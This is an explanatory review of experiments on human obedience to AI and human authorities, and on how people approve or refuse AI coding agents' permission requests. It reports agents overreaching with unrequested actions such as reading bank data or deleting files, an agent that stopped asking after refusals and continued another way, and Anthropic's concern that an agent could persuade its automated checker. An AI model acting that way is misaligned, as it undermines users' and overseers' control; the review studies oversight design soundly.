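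Compliance with another Prolific user's rule was 55.0 per cent in the earlier experiments and 63.9 per cent in the later one. That gap is larger than the gap between any two rule setters within either set. One possible reason is the cost of obeying. In the earlier experiments, each coin was worth 10 pence and the coins task counted towards the bonus half of the time, so waiting for the sign cost 60 pence on average. The two sets also differed in other ways, including the date, but the cost of obeying may well matter more in this task than who sets the rule.

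Who sets a rule does matter in some settings. In another experiment, almost 1,300 supporters and opponents of Donald Trump were less willing to accept a restriction imposed by a political opponent than the same one imposed by an ally. According to IZA, a labour economics institute in Bonn, the gap disappeared once the researchers accounted for how malevolent the rule setter's motives seemed. ChatGPT may have done as well as a stranger partly because participants saw no ill will in either, though nobody asked them whether they did.

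### An instruction to discriminate

*Employees Adhere More to Unethical Instructions from Human Than AI Supervisors* (Lanz, Briker and Gerpott, 2023) reports four experiments with 1,701 people on instructions that harm someone. In the first, 491 people played a human resources officer at a company in financial trouble. They had to recommend a pay cut of up to $5,000 for Jamie Williams, a personal assistant who earned $38,500 and had a two-year-old child.

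After participants made a first recommendation, their supervisor told them that Williams, as a single parent, would probably be absent more often and should therefore lose more than the average employee. The supervisor named a figure of $4,151, and participants then made their final recommendation. For some participants the supervisor was Alex Davie, a senior human resources specialist, and for the others it was a computer program called CompNet. Both had the power to decide the participant's own promotion and pay. A separate group of 151 people judged the instruction clearly wrong, rating it 2.13 on a scale from one (absolutely morally wrong) to seven (absolutely morally right).

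The researchers measured how far each person moved towards the supervisor's figure:

adherence = (final cut − first cut) ÷ (supervisor's cut − first cut)

A score of zero means the person kept their first figure, and a score of one means they adopted the supervisor's. The average was 0.24 with the AI and 0.31 with the human. For someone who first suggested cutting $1,000, those averages mean final cuts of about $1,756 and $1,977. The difference is statistically reliable but small, at 0.24 standard deviations.

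With either supervisor, people moved on average less than a third of the way to the figure. Some of that movement may not be obedience, because people's estimates tend to shift towards any number they have just read. A group that saw the figure without a supervisor would have shown how strong this effect was. But the effect should have been the same for both supervisors, so it does not explain the gap between them.

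Authority of position could explain the gap if people recognise a human boss more readily than an artificial one. Consistent with this, the gap was larger among people who reported that they generally obey their superiors without dissent. If these people deferred to anyone in the role of supervisor, they should have followed CompNet about as much as Davie. But the researchers checked 11 characteristics for such patterns, so this one needs to be tested again in a new study.

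Authority of knowledge is another possible explanation. Lanz and colleagues note that participants may have assumed a human supervisor knew things about Williams from personal contact, which could have made the larger cut seem justified. Neither description included anything about Williams' performance, so participants could imagine a reason.

### Whether a supervisor needs a mind

Lanz and colleagues favour perceived mind as the explanation, meaning the degree to which people think a supervisor can plan, think or feel. In the first experiment, participants rated the AI 1.8 points lower than the human on a seven-point scale of perceived mind. Each extra point was associated with 0.09 more adherence.

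This is weak evidence that perceived mind was the cause, because the researchers measured it after people had made their decision, and the decision could have influenced the ratings. Perceived mind was also only one of four possible causes that the researchers compared with people's written explanations. Its correlation with the explanations was 0.28, nearly the same as the 0.27 for belief that the supervisor was prejudiced.

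The researchers estimate that the AI's lower perceived mind reduced adherence by 0.14, but adherence was only 0.07 lower with the AI than with the human. Either something else about the AI increased adherence by about 0.07, or the estimate is too high.

The second and third experiments are more informative because the researchers varied how much mind the supervisors seemed to have and randomly assigned people to them. In the second, one AI supervisor was named Alex Davie, had a humanlike voice and high computing power, and was described as able to experience emotions. The other, CompNet, had a robotic voice, low computing power and no emotions. In the third, one human supervisor was known for empathy and foresight, while the other had difficulty with both.

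| Supervisor | Perceived mind (1–7) | Adherence | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Second experiment** | | | |
| Human | 4.37 | 0.37 | 140 |
| AI with emotions and a humanlike voice | 3.29 | 0.27 | 145 |
| AI without emotions, with a robotic voice | 2.47 | 0.27 | 158 |
| **Third experiment** | | | |
| Human with empathy and foresight | 5.06 | 0.42 | 138 |
| Human with little of either | 3.60 | 0.26 | 148 |
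| AI | 2.66 | 0.27 | 161 |

Giving the AI more of a mind made no difference to adherence. If the link in the first experiment were causal, adherence should have risen by about 0.07, which is at the limit of what the data can exclude. The AI's humanlike voice and name should have increased its social presence, so this result is also some evidence against presence as an explanation.

With human supervisors, people moved 42 per cent of the way towards the empathetic, far-sighted supervisor's figure and 26 per cent of the way towards the other's. This is good evidence that the description mattered, but the description changed more than perceived mind. A boss who has trouble thinking things through is less competent, so the description also reduced authority of knowledge. People may also assume that someone known for compassion had a good reason for a harsh decision.

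Perceived mind doesn't explain the third experiment's other comparison either. Participants rated the less thoughtful human almost a point higher than the AI on perceived mind, yet followed the two equally. Lanz and colleagues suggest that people may expect more of a human than of an AI, so a human who falls short loses influence despite seeming to have more of a mind.

A series of experiments by a researcher named Scott-Sharoni, described by Georgia Tech, suggests that humanlike AI can even have less influence on behaviour than robotic AI. In one experiment, people played a game in which each side chose whether to cooperate. They became less cooperative over time when a humanlike AI did not cooperate, but not when a robotic AI did the same. Scott-Sharoni attributes the difference in influence to automation bias, the tendency to see machines as more objective than people.

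People may be more likely to follow an AI that seems able to plan, because they think it knows better, and less likely to follow one that seems to have feelings, because they no longer think it impartial. Lanz and colleagues varied computing power and emotions together, so these effects could have cancelled each other out. Varying them separately would better test the effect of perceived mind.

### A smaller bonus for a stranger

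In the first three experiments, Jamie Williams was fictional and nobody lost any pay. In the fourth, the researchers paired 320 people with partners who were online at the same time and asked them to recommend a bonus of up to a dollar for the partner's performance in a one-minute concentration task. Participants believed their recommendation would affect what the partner earned.

Every participant then saw the same made-up profile of an unemployed single parent with a child under three. After participants made their first recommendation, a survey instructor wrote that single parents of young children are often tired or distracted, and proposed an eight-cent bonus. The instructor was either Alex Davie, shown with a photograph of a man, or CompNet, shown with an animation of spinning circles.

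Adherence averaged 0.29 with the AI and 0.40 with the human. On average, someone who first recommended 50 cents would have lowered it to about 38 cents for the AI and 33 cents for the human. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the difference in adherence runs from 0.03 to 0.19, so the gap is probably real but could be much smaller or larger than 0.11.

This makes it unlikely that people resisted the AI only because the earlier harm was imaginary. But the fourth experiment has another weakness as a test of obedience. Participants could earn up to 20 cents by correctly predicting their partner's performance, so anyone who thought the instructor knew more about this had a financial reason to follow the advice. The human also appealed to previous experience and the AI to data, and some people may have found experience more convincing. The gap could therefore reflect differences in expected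 accuracy as much as in rank.

### Why ChatGPT matched a person and CompNet did not

The yes-or-no choice in the coins task is a cruder measure than the adherence score, but that probably doesn't explain why the task showed no gap. A gap as large as the one in the first pay-cut experiment would be roughly ten percentage points in the coins task, and the results rule out a human advantage of that size.

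The most obvious difference is that the coins task compared the AI with an anonymous stranger, while the pay-cut experiments compared it with a boss who could decide the participant's promotion. If people grant authority based on position more readily to humans, an AI would do worse than a human supervisor but not worse than a human with no position. This would explain both results, although it doesn't easily explain why the less thoughtful human boss did no better than the AI.

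The two instructions also differed in who lost money when people obeyed. A person who waits for the plus sign gives up only their own money, so they have little reason to ask who made the rule or why. Cutting a parent's pay hurts someone else, and a participant who has doubts may want to know that a responsible person has considered the case. A human supervisor can also take some of the blame. Suri and colleagues expect that people may react more strongly to the nature of the rule setter when a rule has moral consequences.

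The dates may also matter. The paper on pay cuts appeared online in March 2023, less than four months after the release of ChatGPT, so most of its participants had probably never taken instructions from a chatbot. CompNet was also an invented product. By December 2025, very many people were familiar with ChatGPT. No experiment has yet given both tasks to the same group of people, so nobody can say how much of the difference is due to rank, harm or familiarity.

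A more recent experiment on moral questions somewhat supports the idea that familiarity has narrowed the gap. In *A phenomenon of AI-conformity*, Venerina, Koch and colleagues (2026) had 165 people in Russia answer 18 dilemmas, such as whether to sacrifice one life to save several. Some joined a video call with six actors who posed as fellow participants and all gave the same answers. Others heard answers in a synthetic voice that they believed came from an AI. For one group, the voice added a sentence or two of moral reasoning. On 12 of the dilemmas, the actors or the AI gave answers that most people would reject.

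The AI that gave reasons influenced people about as much as the six humans did, while the AI that gave only answers influenced them less. On the paper's index, where lower scores mean more conformity, the averages were 1.12 for the humans, 1.23 for the AI with reasons and 1.56 for the AI without them. The paper does not clearly explain how it derived the answers it used to measure conformity, which is a reason for some caution about the index.

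Nobody in this experiment told participants what to do, so it concerns conformity rather than obedience. The effect of the explanations suggests that people were weighing arguments, or were more willing to believe an AI that could give reasons. But reasons alone can't explain why participants followed CompNet less than the human supervisor, since both gave the same reason for cutting the single parent's pay.

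## When AI agents ask their overseers for permission

People who followed ChatGPT's rule or CompNet's pay cut were taking instructions from an AI. An AI agent, a system that carries out tasks by running commands or sending messages, instead takes instructions from a person and sometimes has to ask permission before it acts. Developers have relied on these requests to stop agents from doing damage, so it matters why people grant them.

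### How a permission request works

A coding agent has two main parts. A language model decides what to do next and writes it out as a tool call, such as a command to run or a file to change. A program called the harness carries out the call on the user's computer and returns the result to the model, which then writes the next call. Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, explain that this cycle can repeat hundreds of times in a session, and that the harness may ask the user to approve a call before carrying it out.

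In one example, a user tells Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to replace the word "hello" with "replaced" in a file outside the project folder. Codex displays the question "Would you like to run the following command?" and a line of shell script. The script checks that the file exists, makes the replacement, and then searches the file for both words. One possible answer is "Yes, and don't ask again for sed -i", which would also let Codex make later edits with the same command without asking. The user has to work out from the code that the only change is to one word in one file.

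Agents differ in how often they ask. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, originally asked by default before every file write and shell command, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026). Since August 2026, new sessions on most individual and team plans have started in a mode where a second AI system checks the agent's actions and the user sees far fewer requests.

### What an agent's request can draw on

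The overseer holds the authority of position. The agent works for the user and has no rank, so a person who grants an unwise request is not obeying an order. The overseer may instead assume that the agent knows best what the task needs, which would be authority of knowledge. The agent may also have borrowed authority if it seems to have the backing of its vendor or of the employer who installed it. Or the agent's social presence may make it awkward to refuse, as some people found when a robot objected to being switched off. An agent that chats in the first person has more social presence than a line of code in a terminal window, which has little.

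Another, simpler reason to approve a request is that the overseer wants the task done. Someone who asks an agent to repair a program and then lets it run the tests is pursuing their own goal. Approving such a request is compliance, but it is evidence of deference only if the person would have decided against the action on its merits.

### How often people approve

Anthropic has published two approval rates for Claude Code's permission prompts: 93 per cent in *How we built Claude Code auto mode* and 97 per cent in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Both articles promote an automated check as a replacement for the prompts, so the company had a reason to draw attention to these numbers. The rates are also weak evidence of deference, because most commands that a coding agent runs are harmless. An overseer who read every request carefully might also approve 97 per cent of them.

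Claude Code users reject 39 per cent of the plans it presents for approval, compared with 3 per cent of its requests for individual actions, although the agent and the vendor are the same in both cases. If people approved individual actions because they deferred to the agent or disliked turning it down, they should also hesitate to reject its plans. The comparison isn't clean, since a plan is easier to read than a shell command and more likely to need changes. Still, the difference is hard to reconcile with any general reluctance to refuse the agent.

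Many users turn off some or all permission requests. In June 2026, 49.5 per cent of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that let some shell commands run without a prompt, and many of these rules were broad enough to allow almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started with the prompts switched off. These users are getting rid of requests rather than giving in to them, which suggests that the interruptions bother them more than refusing does.

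### Whether people judge the action

If people deferred to agents, they would grant most requests, whatever the action. The best test of this so far is Yan (2026), *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* In August 2026, 113 US residents who did not work in software supervised a simulated assistant through a scripted day of email, travel and errands. Of the assistant's 18 actions, 11 were necessary for its assigned tasks and seven went beyond them (overreach). Each request described the action in plain words, such as "Book your 6:00 AM airport ride for $35", above buttons marked "Allow" and "Deny".

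One group decided on every action. A second group decided only on the ten actions that an AI reviewer had not cleared, including all seven cases of overreach. People in the third group wrote their own rules before the day began. For each of four kinds of action (spending money, sending or publishing something, deleting something, and accessing private information), they chose whether the assistant could go ahead, had to ask, or could never do it.

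Yan found that such rules protected people less than deciding case by case. The third group blocked about 40 per cent of the overreach, compared with 60 per cent in the group that decided on everything. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the difference is 8 to 32 percentage points. People had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so most decisions came back to them during the day. Of the 148 overreach actions that went ahead in this group, users had approved 133 when asked, and the other 15 ran automatically because a rule allowed them.

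The table shows how often people approved each overreach action when the assistant asked.

| Overreach action | Decided on everything | AI reviewer first | Own rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call the airport to confirm the flight | 88% | 84% | 100% |
| Add $12 travel insurance | 35% | 50% | 61% |
| Permanently delete an old work timesheet | 35% | 36% | 59% |
| Read recent bank transactions | 35% | 41% | 65% |
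| Post publicly that the user is travelling | 21% | 30% | 48% |
| Buy a $25 airport lounge pass | 32% | 39% | 61% |
| Read private messages | 35% | 43% | 74% |
| All seven | 40% | 46% | 67% |

Among people who decided on everything, approval ranged from 21 per cent for the public post to 88 per cent for the phone call, although the same assistant made both requests in the same style. They were clearly judging the actions to some extent. Yan classified the seven actions as overreach, but participants may have seen some of them differently. Many travellers would be glad if an assistant called the airport unprompted, so approving the call was not necessarily a mistake or a sign of deference.

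Selection explains only part of the higher approval rate among people with their own rules. Anyone who had banned a kind of action never saw requests for it, but even when the actions that a rule settled in advance are included, the 133 approvals make up 54 per cent of the group's 245 overreach actions, still well above 40 per cent. Yan's data cannot show what explains the rest of the gap. Perhaps people who had told the assistant to ask took each request as a sign that it was behaving properly. Some of this group also joined after random assignment had ended, although the people assigned at random showed a similar difference in blocking.

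Yan's closest evidence of deference is that some people approved things they had earlier said they would never want. The assistant asked people with their own rules about actions of this kind 56 times, and they approved 24 of the requests. But the earlier questions had stated that the user had not asked for the action. One described the assistant looking through financial accounts "which you didn't ask it to open", while the later request only proposed to read recent bank transactions. People may have changed their minds or yielded to the assistant, or they may not have noticed that the action went beyond the task.

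Professional users also say they judge requests by the action the agent proposes. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered questions about permissions. Of those 107, 98.1 per cent said they were more likely to grant read-only access than other permissions. About two thirds were less likely to approve a request that did not fit the task, and 61.7 per cent said they would never give an agent access to sensitive data.

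The survey offers some support for borrowed authority, since 57.0 per cent said they were more likely to grant permission when they trusted the tool or its vendor. But that answer covers both the vendor's reputation and the person's own experience with the tool, and someone who has watched an agent work well for months has good reason to trust it whatever the vendor's reputation. None of the people Salerno and colleagues quote says that refusing felt rude or that the agent had a right to go ahead. This is only weak evidence against social motives, because the survey's answer options came from the interviews and people don't always recognise such motives in themselves.

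### Habit, fatigue and time pressure

Approval fatigue is the loss of attention that comes from answering too many requests. Habit is slightly different, because even a well-rested person can click "yes" automatically after a long run of harmless commands. Either could produce very high approval rates without any deference.

A third of the practitioners surveyed said they had become less careful about permission requests over time, and a fifth said they approved them by default. One interviewee complained that "every 10 seconds I have to click something". Others blamed deadlines. A developer with three hours to deliver work said he would read nothing, test the result, and ship it if it worked. Almost half of the respondents said they read requests carefully, but people tend to overestimate how careful they are.

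Anthropic measured attention directly in an experiment with 1,053 paid professional testers. Partway through a coding session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6 per cent) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 per cent early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts. The automated check blocked 89 per cent of the same commands.

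Fatigue or habit could explain the fall from 17 to 5 per cent. So could growing trust, since each harmless command gives an overseer more reason to expect the next one to be harmless. Researchers could tell fatigue from trust by giving testers a break, which should relieve only fatigue, or by switching them to an unfamiliar agent, which should reduce only trust. If Anthropic did not randomize when the dangerous prompt appeared, the people who saw it late may also have been those who clicked through prompts fastest.

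About 83 per cent of testers approved the command early on, so fatigue cannot explain their approval. The experimental setting may be one reason. The testers knew that somebody was evaluating them, and they were working in an environment built for the study, with none of their own code at risk, so they could reasonably have assumed that nothing there would do any harm. In that case, some of the approvals came from trust in the people running the study and would be less common in real work.

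Yan's results do not fit a simple account of fatigue either. People who decided on all 18 actions approved less overreach than those with their own rules, who answered about 11 requests on average. But a session of about 11 minutes is probably too short to tire anyone, so the results are weak evidence about a full working day.

A widely drawn conclusion is that agents should ask less often. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, supports it with a model, not a study of human reviewers. The model assumes that a reviewer catches every dangerous action up to some capacity C and then becomes less reliable with each further request. After ℓ requests, the chance of catching a dangerous action is

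r(ℓ) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, ℓ − C))

With a capacity of 25, for example, reliability starts to fall after the 25th request and reaches its minimum of 20 per cent at the 65th. Turan applied this to 125 possible agent actions, which a program had scored for risk. If the program sent every action to the reviewer, 57 per cent of the dangerous ones got through. If it sent only the riskiest 64 per cent, 42 per cent of the dangerous ones got through, because the reviewer was less tired when they arrived.

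Turan says that this result follows from the assumption that reviewers tire in this way, and the numbers in the formula do not come from measurements of people. Anthropic's testers got worse with more prompts, but even at the start they caught far less than Turan assumes. If fresh reviewers miss most of the dangerous commands, asking less often will not help much unless the requests improve.

### Requests that people cannot judge

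An overseer may also approve a harmful action because the request doesn't reveal what the action would do. Zhong and colleagues analysed 290 public reports, from February 2024 to March 2026, of agents damaging, deleting or leaking files, or of flaws that could let them do so. Missing or poorly informed review by the user contributed to 105 of these cases. The agent's actions ran with automatic approval in 80 of them, and a prompt gave the user too little information in 31. A few cases involved both.

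Automatic approval accounts for most of the 105 cases, and it is the clearest evidence against deference, because nobody can defer to a request they never see. Users who approved one of the 31 uninformative prompts may have been guessing, since a prompt may show, for instance, that the agent wants to run a particular script but not what the script does. We can't tell from these reports how often this happens, because people seldom write publicly about a request that they refused or that turned out to be harmless. The user was usually not the only weak point. Mistakes by the model contributed to 168 cases and failures of the harness to 218.

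*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) tests how much information matters to people deciding on an agent's requests. Eighty volunteers each decided on 12 requests, half of which broke the user's instructions. In one scenario, the user had allowed the agent to send an auditor only summary totals. The agent then asked to send the auditor a file it had built from the raw invoices. The recipient was approved and the file name looked ordinary, so the request seemed fine to anyone who did not know where the file came from.

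Each volunteer saw one of four kinds of request.

| What the request showed | Approved when unsafe | Approved when legitimate | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| The exact action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
| The exact action, the user's instructions and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, organised around the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

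Unsafe approvals fell by 31 percentage points between the short description and the organised version, while legitimate approvals fell by only six, so better-informed people were more selective. The agent had the same authority in every version, so a large part of the unsafe approvals with the short description came from missing information, not deference. The effect of moving from the log to the organised version is less certain. After adjustment, the estimated reduction in unsafe approvals was 7.9 points, with a 95 per cent interval from about 20 points fewer to 4 points more.

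Even when given the most information, people approved about a quarter of the unsafe requests. Some probably misunderstood the evidence, and others may have trusted the agent over what they had read. The experiment had only 20 people per version, all unpaid. Half of the requests were unsafe, but unsafe requests are much rarer in ordinary work, and people who almost never see one may stop reading even a very good explanation.

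Lack of information probably explains less of what happened with Anthropic's testers, because they tested software for a living and the command's text made the danger clear. No single explanation covers both experiments, since volunteers can read carefully and still miss a danger that the request doesn't reveal, while professionals can miss even an obvious danger if they hardly look.

### Automation bias

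Automation bias is the tendency to accept what an automated system produces instead of checking it. An overseer with this bias takes an agent's proposal of a command as a sign that the command is right. This overlaps with authority of knowledge if the overseer believes the agent knows better. But people may also check less simply because a machine has taken over the work, without any view about whether it is more competent than they are.

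The evidence for this bias in permission decisions is indirect. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 31.8 per cent said they watched an agent less closely once it had proved reliable, and 55.1 per cent were more willing to grant requests when safeguards limited risky actions. Both responses can be sensible. They become a bias when they keep someone from noticing a bad request, which the survey did not measure. Many respondents were not especially credulous, since 62.6 per cent had doubts about whether agents were doing what they claimed.

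Automation bias also fits permission requests poorly. A medical program that announces a diagnosis gives the doctor a conclusion to agree with, whereas an agent that asks for permission leaves the decision to the person. People may still assume that the harness would already have blocked anything truly dangerous. They would then be trusting the vendor's safeguards, which is closer to borrowed authority than to faith in the agent.

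### What would point to deference

Habit, fatigue, haste and poor information can account for most of these results, but they don't rule out deference. The most convincing evidence of deference would be overseers who read a request, understood what it would do, thought it a bad idea and still approved it. Hossain and colleagues tested comprehension as well as decisions, so their data may already show how often people approved unsafe actions they understood. The researchers would still need to know whether those people misjudged the action or went against their own judgement.

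Another test would keep the facts in the request the same and change how it is presented. If people approved more often when the vendor's or employer's name appeared, borrowed authority would be a likely cause. If they approved more often when the agent used a name and a friendly voice, social presence would be a likely cause. If fatigue is the main cause, neither change should matter much, and people should examine the first request of the morning far more closely than the fiftieth.

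### Better requests

Developers can already act on some of these findings, though researchers have tested few of the changes on people who oversee agents.

Showing the effects of an action has the best support, because Hossain and colleagues tested it on human reviewers. Their most effective version stated what the action would do and linked the statement to the recorded events behind it, without telling the reviewer whether to approve. They warn that a confident but wrong summary could cause automation bias, and they did not test how people respond to one. Another option is to let people review the effects after the agent has acted. Zhong and colleagues built a file system that holds back an agent's changes until the user accepts them and asks in advance only about sensitive files. On 112 routine tasks, agents succeeded as often as before with fewer interruptions, but this result does not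 show how well people judge the changes at the end.

A request should also say who wants the action and why. "You asked for this" is a different reason from "the agent thinks this would help", and Yan's participants saw neither when the assistant proposed to read their bank transactions. Practitioners already say they are less willing to approve actions that do not fit the task. Hossain and colleagues' third version reminded reviewers of the user's instructions, but it also added the log, so nobody has yet tested such a statement by itself on overseers. Saying who wants the action also carries a risk, because in the pilot study by Weerawardhana and colleagues, naming a specialist as the sender made people somewhat more willing to comply with a robot. A request should therefore include a line such as "required by your security team" only when the harness can verify it.

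Keeping persuasive and personal language out of an agent's requests is a reasonable precaution, but its effect on overseers is untested. The closest evidence concerns the AI system that checks Claude Code's actions. Anthropic does not let this system read the agent's messages, because the agent might persuade it to make a bad decision. When Anthropic included the messages and the results of earlier tool calls, the checker was worse at spotting actions that went too far. Both were added together, so the messages may not have caused the decline, and people may react differently from a model. But pleas from robots and companion chatbots do influence some people, which is reason enough for an agent to write "delete 14 files from the archive folder" without adding that it would like to help.

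Refusing should be as easy as approving. A person who turns down a request often can't tell what the agent will do next. One practitioner interviewed by Salerno and colleagues refused several requests. The agent then stopped asking and carried on in another way, and he couldn't tell whether it was still respecting his wishes. Salerno and colleagues recommend separate answers for refusing one action and for ruling out the whole approach. The high rejection rate for plans suggests that people refuse when they can see what they are rejecting and expect a better proposal. But no study has tested easier and harder ways of refusing with overseers.

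Finally, people can reduce the number of requests they receive by setting rules in advance, but only if those rules settle the decision. In Yan's simulated day, a "never" rule for private information would have blocked two overreach actions without stopping anything the tasks required. Only ten of the 35 people who wrote rules chose it, while 23 asked the assistant to check with them each time.

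## What the experiments show together, and a design that would separate the causes

The experiments on AI agents' permission requests varied how much overseers knew and when they decided, but not how present the agent seemed or who was behind it. The evidence on the effects of presence and sponsor comes from the work with people, robots and chatbots. In the table, "sponsor" means whoever people take to be behind a request, such as a university or an employer.

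| Experiment | What varied | What stayed the same | Behaviour measured | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Milgram, orders by telephone | Presence, and surveillance with it | Rank, institution | Giving the strongest shock | Much lower by telephone |
| Milgram, ordinary man giving orders | Position (put in charge or self-appointed) | His presence in the room | Giving the strongest shock | Higher when put in charge |
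| Milgram, Bridgeport office | Sponsor | Experimenter, procedure | Giving the strongest shock | Lower, but possibly by chance |
| Cormier and colleagues | Presence, position, knowledge and sponsor (man or robot) | Task, job of experimenter | Renaming files for 80 minutes | Lower for the robot |
| Geiskkovitch and colleagues | Presence (type of machine) | Task, job of experimenter | Renaming files for 80 minutes | No clear difference |
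| Schneeberger and colleagues | Presence (animated character or actor) | Script, screen, job of instructor | Embarrassing tasks completed | No clear difference |
| Bainbridge and colleagues | Presence (room or video) | Robot, requests | Throwing books away | Higher in the room |
| *Robot Authority in Human-Robot Teaming*, room or video | Presence | Script, surveillance, job of coach | Extra practice | Higher in the room, but borderline |
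| *Robot Authority in Human-Robot Teaming*, woman or robot | Presence, position and voice | Script, job of coach | Extra practice | Much higher for the woman |
| Chang and colleagues | Presence (chatty or clipped manner) | Robot, requests | Requests followed | Slightly higher for the chatty robot |
| Saunderson and Nejat | Position, and a human experimenter's backing | Robot, type of advice | Changing an answer | Lower when the robot was in charge |
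| Hinds and colleagues | Position (title only) | Partner, task | Consulting the partner | No clear difference |
| Cao and colleagues | Position and knowledge (legitimacy of power) | Robot's control over decisions | Complying with the robot | Higher when its power seemed legitimate |
| Horstmann and colleagues | Presence (objection or silence) | Robot, experimenter's offer | Leaving the robot on | Higher after an objection |
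| Salem and colleagues | Knowledge (faulty or working robot) | Setting, requests | Carrying out odd requests | No clear difference |
| Weerawardhana and colleagues | Sponsor (specialist named or not) | Robot, requests | Saying they would comply | Slightly higher when named |
| Suri and colleagues | Presence (ChatGPT or a stranger) | Rule, cost, experimenter | Waiting for a signal | No clear difference |
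| Pay-cut experiments | Presence, and perhaps knowledge (AI or human boss) | Title, instruction | Moving towards an unfair figure | Lower for the AI |

### The pattern and its exceptions

People usually did more for someone in the same room than for someone at a distance, and more of them spared a robot that objected to being switched off. The evidence that presence was the cause is uneven, though. When Milgram's experimenter gave orders by telephone, he also could no longer watch the participants, and the result for coaches was borderline. Changing a machine's shape made little difference.

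Studies conflict on whether people comply more with machines that seem human. *Studying the Effects of Robot Intervention on School Shooters in Virtual Reality* cites work by Agrawal and Williams in which people complied more often with a robot security guard if they perceived it as more human-like. *Employees Adhere Less to Moral Behavior Advice from AI Supervisors* (Xu, Zhao and Yu, 2024) also found that people followed an AI supervisor's ethical advice more when it seemed more human. But in the experiments that Georgia Tech describes, humanlike AI had less influence than robotic AI, and in a driving simulation people did not consistently obey either. The tasks may explain the difference. Someone who ignores moral advice may worry about looking bad to an adviser that seems human, while a driver may prefer a machine that seems impartial. This is only a guess, because the experiments differed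 in many other ways.

A title alone did not increase compliance. Students relied no more on a robot "supervisor" than on a robot "peer", and the robot Pepper had less influence when it ran the session. But people obeyed Milgram's ordinary man more once the experimenter had put him in charge, and they complied more with robot leaders whose power seemed legitimate. This suggests that people follow authority granted by someone they accept, and give little weight to authority that a machine merely claims. But the experiments with Pepper and the robot leaders changed more than the robot's position, so position alone may not explain their results.

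Some compliance may depend on neither presence nor authority. Suri and colleagues list earlier experiments in which following arbitrary rules cost people money, such as waiting for an on-screen traffic light to turn green. The experimenter had set the rules, and between 51 and 65 per cent of people followed them, although there was no penalty for breaking them. ChatGPT's 64 per cent falls within that range. Suri and colleagues attribute this to respect for rules and to social expectations. A test of deference to machines therefore needs a group that sees a bare request, to show how much a voice or an employer's backing adds to compliance.

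### Why people usually outdo robots

The gaps between humans and robots were widest in the file-renaming and coaching experiments. But replacing a person with a robot changes presence, standing and apparent competence together, so the gaps cannot show which of these caused them.

Xu and colleagues attribute people's lower compliance with AI supervisors to lower evaluation apprehension, the worry about being judged. That worry requires social presence, the sense that someone is there and taking notice. It also depends on authority of position, because people worry more about a boss's opinion than a passer-by's. A robot could have less of both, which makes the two causes hard to separate.

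Machines had about as much influence as humans when the human was only on a screen or was a stranger without rank. But in the pay-cut experiments, a human boss who only sent written messages still had more influence than an AI, so physical presence cannot be the only advantage humans have.

In one experiment, a robot had more influence than a person. *Social influence under uncertainty in interaction with peers, robots and computers* (2021) measured how far people moved from their own estimates towards a partner's, on a scale where 0.5 means giving both equal weight. The averages were 0.35 for a robot, 0.26 for a computer and 0.23 for another person. The other person was a peer, so had no advantage of rank. If people expected machines to be more accurate, that could explain why both machines had more influence than the person, but not why the robot had more than the computer. The robot's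 body may have added to its influence, or people may have thought it was more capable than the computer.

### Crossing presence with authority

A factorial experiment varies two or more things and tests every combination of them, so researchers can estimate the effect of each and see whether it depends on the others. Karli and colleagues (2023) used this design in a cooking task. They made a robot either a supervisor or a subordinate, and had it respond to its own errors with either an explanation or a promise.

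An experiment on people who oversee AI agents could vary presence, authority and source attribution. Participants would supervise an agent through a simulated working day and approve or refuse its requests. Half would get the requests as plain text from an unnamed program. The other half would hear a named agent speak the same words, which would also stay on the screen so that nobody had to remember them.

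To vary authority, the researchers would tell half of the participants that the operations manager had put whoever chose the steps in charge of maintenance but had not reviewed any of the requests. The other half would be told nothing about the manager's backing. If the first group didn't know that the requests were unreviewed, they could take the manager's backing as evidence that the actions were safe. The experiment then could not separate the effect of position from reliance on the manager's knowledge.

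To vary source attribution, the researchers would tell participants either that the agent had chosen each step itself or that it was passing on steps chosen by a colleague of their own rank. If the manager's backing increased approval equally in both cases, people would seem to accept that a manager can delegate authority to a machine. If it increased approval only for the colleague's steps, they would be reserving that authority for people.

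These three factors make eight groups. Suppose that the four groups whose agent chose its own steps approved requests at the following rates, which are invented:

| | No stated backing | Stated backing |
|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 35% | 55% |
| Named speaking agent | 40% | 70% |

A main effect is the average difference one factor makes across the levels of the other. The interaction is how much one factor's effect changes with the level of the other.

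- Presence: (70 + 40) ÷ 2 − (55 + 35) ÷ 2 = 55 − 45 = 10 points
- Authority: (70 + 55) ÷ 2 − (40 + 35) ÷ 2 = 62.5 − 37.5 = 25 points
- Interaction: (70 − 55) − (40 − 35) = 15 − 5 = 10 points

In this example, authority matters more than presence. Presence adds ten points on average, but the speaking agent gains 15 points when it has the manager's backing and only five when it does not. People might find it easy to refuse a friendly voice unless it also has some right to ask. A researcher who tested voices only on agents without backing would see the five-point gain and could easily conclude that presence hardly matters.

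The requests should be ones that about half of people approve, because a ceiling effect would distort the interaction.

### How many people the experiment needs

Researchers usually want at least an 80 per cent chance of detecting an effect that exists, which they call 80 per cent power. For two groups with true approval rates p₁ and p₂, the number of people needed in each group is approximately

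n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

The 1.96 comes from the usual 5 per cent threshold for significance and the 0.84 from the 80 per cent power. For rates of 60 and 50 per cent, the formula gives 7.84 × 0.49 ÷ 0.01, or about 385 people per group. A slightly stricter formula gives 388, so researchers should plan for roughly 390.

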